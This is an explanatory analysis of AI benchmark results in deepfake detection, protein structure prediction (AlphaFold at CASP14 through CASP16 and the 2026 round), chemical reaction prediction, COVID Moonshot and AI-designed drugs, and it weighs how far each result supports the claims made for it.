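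Detectors that score well on such datasets have done much worse on videos that people share online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video that users of social media and a free detection service had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The best freely available detector had an AUC of 0.63, down from 0.96 on older datasets, including Facebook's. The best commercial detector reached 0.79 and classified 78% of the videos correctly. Users often flag videos that they can't judge themselves, so this collection is probably harder than typical online video. Old training data also contributed to the low scores. After further training on 60% of the collection, the freely available detector scored 0.82 on the rest.

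Miyachi and Uys's system scored 0.822 on the videos in this collection without being tuned for them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, it caught only 24% of the fakes. If one upload in a thousand were fake, it would raise about 42 false alarms for every fake it caught. The 24% figure is easier to believe because the two developers were testing their own product and had good reason to leave it out.

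Scores have held up better in some recent contests with hidden tests. In the NTIRE 2026 challenge, teams had to spot altered faces in photographs that the organisers had blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner's AUC was 0.9218 on the public test and 0.9168 on the hidden one. The team that led the public test fell from 0.9234 to 0.8691 on the hidden test and came third. Teams had 24 hours and one submission for the public test, so they had little chance to tune their programs to it. But all the images came from the same collection of celebrity faces, which makes this an easier test of unfamiliar material than Facebook's internet clips. In SAFE, the best AUC was 0.93 on untouched videos and 0.82 after ordinary processing such as compression and resizing.

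A detector can also score well without much skill at spotting forgery in particular. In June 2026, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, took a general video model that had not been trained to detect fakes and, without changing it, fitted a weighted sum of its internal values to separate real clips from fake ones. On a benchmark covering 31 generators, this method reached an AUC of 88.51, against 89.82 for the best purpose-built detector. Pagon and colleagues infer that the benchmark largely rewards a general grasp of video. The result shows that the purpose-built detectors' special design added very little to the score. It does not prove that they learned the wrong thing, because a general model may also pick up real traces of forgery.

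New video generators have made the task harder still. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark of 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 clips from seven recent generators. Two detectors that had scored 94.3 and 92.3 on a 2025 extended version of Celeb-DF fell to 49.8 and 63.1, and the best of the nine tested scored 69.7. All nine had been trained on a 2019 dataset of altered faces, whereas the new generators produce the whole scene. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single new generator, its AUC rose to at least 93 on three commercial generators not in its training data. Retraining it on a different generator barely changed its average score, and retraining it on a third lowered it.

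People did not do well either. They recognised 52.6% of the fakes, which Shykula and colleagues describe as near chance. That is a little too pessimistic, because people called only 24% of the real clips fake, and someone guessing would have flagged both kinds equally often. But for one generator, LTX 2.3 working from a still image, people recognised only 25.2% of the fakes, which is about how often they called real clips fake.

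Even a detector that passed all these tests would address only part of the harm. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, May 2026) sorted 389 detection papers by the threat they addressed and found that 71% dealt with videos of public figures. The harms that had grown most were sexual images of private people and scams that use cloned voices. Raza counts Facebook's contest among the benchmarks that focus on public figures. That is somewhat unfair, because Facebook chose everyday settings for its videos to reflect the harm deepfakes can do to private people. But the criticism about voices does apply, because Facebook swapped the voices in some of its clips and did not count those changes as deepfakes.

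## AlphaFold at CASP14 and machine learning in drug discovery

The chapter's chart of protein structure prediction shows the results of a blind test, unlike the deepfake chart. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Scientists can read the sequence of amino acids easily, but measuring the shape can take years. Stanford HAI defines the protein folding problem as working out the shape from the sequence.

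### How CASP works

Teams have competed to predict protein structures every two years since 1994 in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Several groups reported rapid progress in the early 1990s, but some may have been "predicting" structures they already knew (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, 2021). John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists therefore set up CASP so that contestants could not know the answers.

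CASP's organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures the laboratories are about to measure, or have measured but not made public. Teams receive the sequences and usually have three weeks to return their predictions, while automatic servers get 72 hours. Independent assessors, who know the teams only by number, then compare the predictions with the measured structures. At CASP14, the 2020 round, 97 research groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, 2021).

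The main score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and compares the position of one carbon atom in each residue (an amino acid within a chain). It calculates the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions, then averages the four percentages. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

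GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Suppose 60% of the residues are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. The score is then (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75.

One badly misplaced loop can't ruin this score the way it can ruin an average distance. But a prediction with every residue 0.9 Å out of place would still get 100. The score also ignores side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the chain, and these matter a great deal to how well a drug fits into a protein.

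As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues describe a prediction that scores 20 as largely random and one that scores 50 as having the right overall fold. Above 80, more and more of the details are right. They consider a prediction as accurate as a laboratory structure at 95, whereas Moult sets that threshold at about 90 because measured structures also contain errors.

### The jump from 2018 to 2020

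The chapter's chart shows the best team's median score at each CASP from 2006 to 2020 on "free-modelling" proteins. These are the hardest class and have no detectable relative of known structure. The AI Index team adapted the chart from DeepMind's blog post *AlphaFold* (2020). Teams could submit several predictions for each protein, and the chart uses the best of five. This measure is slightly generous, since a biologist with five predictions and no measured structure has to guess which one to trust.

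The chart prints no values. DeepMind reports a median score of 87.0 for AlphaFold 2 on the hardest proteins in 2020, about 25 points ahead of the next best predictions, and 92.4 across all proteins. For 2018, when the first AlphaFold won, Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the best predictions for the hardest proteins at just above 60. That figure uses the best result from any team, so it isn't quite the quantity on the chart. The same measure was around 40 before 2018.

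In 2018 AlphaFold had the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins, but in 2020 another group beat it on just four of the 96 proteins and parts of proteins that the assessors scored. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å in 2020, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. Both figures leave out the worst-placed 5% of residues.

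The result was so good that the assessors wondered whether the team had cheated. Lupas's group had laboratory data on a membrane protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure. It offered the protein as an extra target. AlphaFold 2's prediction scored about 80 and was accurate enough for the group to solve the structure. The next best predictions scored about 55 and were too inaccurate to help much. This test is stronger evidence than the ranking alone because nobody had a structure that could have leaked.

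The bars for different years are not strictly comparable, since each CASP uses new proteins. The 2020 free-modelling class had only 23 proteins, according to *Protein Structure Prediction: Challenges, Advances, and the Shift of Research Paradigms*. Part of AlphaFold 2's remaining shortfall may come from the laboratory measurements, which tended to be poorest for the hardest proteins. For one of the lowest-scoring targets, the best predictions fitted the raw laboratory data better than the official structure did.

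### How AlphaFold 2 builds a structure

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a mutation in the other, because the pair still has to fit together. Positions that change together over evolution are therefore likely to be close in space, even if far apart along the chain.

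The neural network keeps two tables, one representing the aligned sequences and the other with an entry for every pair of residues. In each of 48 successive blocks, it uses each table to update the other. It also uses two sides of each triangle of residues to correct the third, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

A second part of the network turns these tables into a structure. It treats every residue as a free-floating piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, then moves and rotates them into place. At this stage it doesn't force neighbouring residues to stay joined, which lets it correct all parts of the protein at once. The result then goes back through the whole network for several more rounds. AlphaFold 2 also estimates how reliable its prediction is for each residue.

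DeepMind trained the system on about 170,000 measured structures. It then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence, and trained a new network on these and the measured structures.

### Physics and "partial" deep learning

Stanford HAI makes two misleading statements about how teams won CASP. The first is that the winning programs had typically relied on physics-based models. According to Lupas and colleagues, the only reliable source of information in the first CASP was the known structure of a related protein, and physical methods such as energy minimisation only seemed to make errors worse. Physical methods later had some impressive successes with small proteins but didn't work on larger ones.

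The statement is better supported for the free-modelling proteins on the chart, which have no known relatives to use as templates. *Improving protein tertiary structure prediction by deep learning and distance prediction in CASP14* explains that traditional programs such as Rosetta built these from short fragments, guided by statistical energy functions. Jumper and colleagues count such statistical approximations as part of the physical approach. But deep learning was already having a significant effect at CASP by 2016, according to *Recent developments in deep learning applied to protein structure prediction* (Kandathil, Greener and Jones, 2019).

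The other statement is that both versions of AlphaFold won through "the partial incorporation of deep learning techniques". This is a fair description of the 2018 version. According to *Deep Learning in Proteomics*, its network predicted the distances between residues, and a separate procedure then searched for a structure that fit them, using some terms from Rosetta to stop atoms from overlapping. Two other groups at the same CASP also used deep networks to predict distances.

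It is wrong for AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues call "a completely different model". After the database search, a single network predicts the positions of the atoms from the aligned sequences. After the 2018 contest, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi had proposed training a network end to end in this way. The network's design includes some physics, but AlphaFold 2 runs a physical simulation only at the end, to correct small violations of chemistry, and this didn't improve the accuracy score.

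Jumper and colleagues published these details four months after the chapter came out. But the blog post where the AI Index team got its chart already described a neural network "trained end-to-end", so the team could have avoided the mistake.

In 2008 the CASP organisers added a contest in refining rough predictions because they assumed that only physical methods could reach atomic accuracy. The organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, later concluded that this assumption seemed to be incorrect, since no refined prediction in 2020 came close to what AlphaFold 2 produced directly.

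### Was the problem solved?

On 30 November 2020, the day of the announcement, MIT Technology Review published *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020), a headline that presented the problem as solved without qualification. CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020), also used the word "solution", but in the text Andriy Kryshtafovych described the problem as "largely solved for single proteins". AlphaFold 2 had scored above 90 on about two thirds of the targets.

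DeepMind used the organisers' word and listed what still had to be worked out: how proteins form complexes, how they interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules, and exactly where all the side chains go. The chapter called AlphaFold "a significant breakthrough", which was more restrained than the headlines.

Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, responded within days in a blog post whose title denied that DeepMind had solved protein folding. Much of the disagreement comes from the term "protein folding", which covers both what shape a sequence ends up in and how it gets there. A typical protein has so many possible shapes that trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe, yet some proteins fold within milliseconds. CASP tests only predictions of the final shape, so even a perfect score would not explain how proteins fold so quickly.

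Lupas and colleagues judged that AlphaFold 2 had partly solved the protein folding problem. They accepted that it could predict the final structure of most single proteins. But a protein's sequence also determines how it folds, how it changes shape and what it binds to, and AlphaFold 2 did not predict these. They dismissed as semantics the objections that a solution requires understanding and that AlphaFold 2 doesn't work from a single sequence.

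The objection about single sequences does matter in practice, however. AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on information about a protein's evolutionary relatives, which the protein itself doesn't need in order to fold. The organisers of the 2026 contest still listed proteins with weak evolutionary information, including some from viruses and parasites, among the weaknesses of current methods.

### What later rounds settled

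In 2022, methods built on AlphaFold greatly improved predictions of protein complexes. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024, extending its predictions to DNA, RNA and possible drugs. That year Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold 2. How proteins fold remained an open question.

For single proteins, the 2024 contest largely confirmed the organisers' 2020 verdict. In *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the assessors called fold prediction for single domains, which are compact units within a protein, "nearly solved" because the contestants had missed none of the targets' folds. Scores had barely risen since 2022. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) attribute this mainly to errors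 in the measured structures. Most proteins that still scored below 90 were large.

Other tasks remained much harder:

- Predictions of protein complexes scored about 0.8 out of 1 for the contacts between chains, but three of the eight complexes involving antibodies or similar molecules had poor results.
- Predictions of RNA were poor unless a related structure was known, probably because there were far fewer RNA structures to train on.
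- Of ten targets that take several shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate.

CASP's organisers changed the 2026 contest accordingly, advising laboratories in the call for targets that a protein AlphaFold 3 can predict well is probably not hard enough. Extending the chapter's chart to 2026 would therefore mean comparing ordinary proteins with ones chosen because current systems predict them poorly.

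The first results appeared at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first for both single proteins and complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. Rankings only compare teams with one another, so they can't show whether accuracy has risen since 2024.

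By then DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team, as Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* in August 2026. The database of more than 200 million predictions stayed online, and researchers elsewhere had already reproduced and extended much of the work. Moult told her that DeepMind had achieved what it set out to do, but that the problems of predicting how proteins change shape and how other molecules bind to them "certainly aren't fully solved yet".

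### Predicting chemical reactions

Drug discovery depends on chemistry as well as binding, since a drug is useless if nobody can make it. The chapter's chemistry benchmark tests whether a program can predict the product of a reaction from its ingredients. Programs can treat this as translation because chemists can write molecules as text. For example, given CCO (ethanol) and CC(=O)O (acetic acid), a program should write the text for ethyl acetate.

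In November 2020, the best system predicted 92% of products correctly with its first answer in a test on reactions from US patents. Stanford HAI reports growth of 15.6% since 2017 but doesn't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. The 2017 score would be about 80% if it is relative and about 76% if it is in percentage points.

The chart also has a line at 76.5% for the best human. That score comes from a separate test, so subtracting it from 92% doesn't give the program's lead over chemists.

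The chapter calls this "chemical synthesis planning", but a plan usually needs several reactions in a row. If a program is right 92% of the time and its errors are independent, it will predict all five steps of a route correctly only about 66% of the time. Planning also means working backwards from the desired molecule, often with several good routes to choose from. The benchmark doesn't test whether the finished molecule would be safe or effective.

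### COVID Moonshot

The chapter's example of machine learning in practice is COVID Moonshot, in which volunteers designed molecules that might stop the coronavirus. The project received more than 2,000 designs in its first week and 15,545 by December 2020. PostEra's software estimated how easily chemists could make each molecule and generated ways to make it. Because people designed the molecules, the project is better evidence that AI can help plan how to make drugs than that it can invent them.

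PostEra's software planned synthesis routes for the first week's designs in under 48 hours. Human chemists would have needed three to four weeks, according to Stanford HAI, which makes the software roughly 10 to 14 times faster. But the chapter describes no trial in which chemists did the same work, and PostEra supplied the project's data. The comparison also covers only the planning, and chemists still had to make and test the molecules.

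In February 2021 the Moonshot scientists aimed to name a clinical candidate, a molecule ready to be prepared for human trials, by the end of March, but they missed that date. They published their main results in *Science* in November 2023. By then they had collected more than 18,000 designs, made over 2,400 compounds and found a promising new family of molecules that block an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce. They shared the data openly, but they had not produced a proven medicine.

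### From predicted structures to medicines

The 2024 CASP tested how far structure prediction could help with this kind of work. The drug companies Roche and Idorsia supplied unpublished data on molecules bound to proteins. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran for comparison, placed the molecules better than any contestant, with a median error of just over 1 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest 1 Å as a realistic error limit for chemists deciding which molecules to make next, so about half of AlphaFold 3's predictions were good enough. The cases were fairly easy because the proteins were well-known drug targets and similar molecules were often already in public databases.

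Chemists also need to know how strongly a molecule binds. The contestants' rankings of binding strength had a Kendall's tau of only 0.42. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so 0.42 means that about 71% were ranked correctly, compared with 50% from guessing. The rankings did not improve when the organisers gave the teams the measured structures, so better structure prediction would not have been enough to identify the molecules that bind most strongly.

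Even a molecule that binds well can fail because it is toxic, breaks down too quickly or acts on a protein that does not matter for the disease. Only trials in people can show whether it works. Rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, is one of the best-known tests of AI in drug discovery because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial was mainly designed to test safety, so the difference is encouraging but far from proof that the drug works.

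Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, got further in clinical trials. Its developers found it using both physical simulation and machine learning. In December 2025, the drug company Takeda announced that the pill had beaten a placebo in phase 3 trials, the large studies that normally come before a request for approval. These results are much better evidence that the drug works, but they don't show how much machine learning contributed, because chemists and physical simulation also had a large part in the design.
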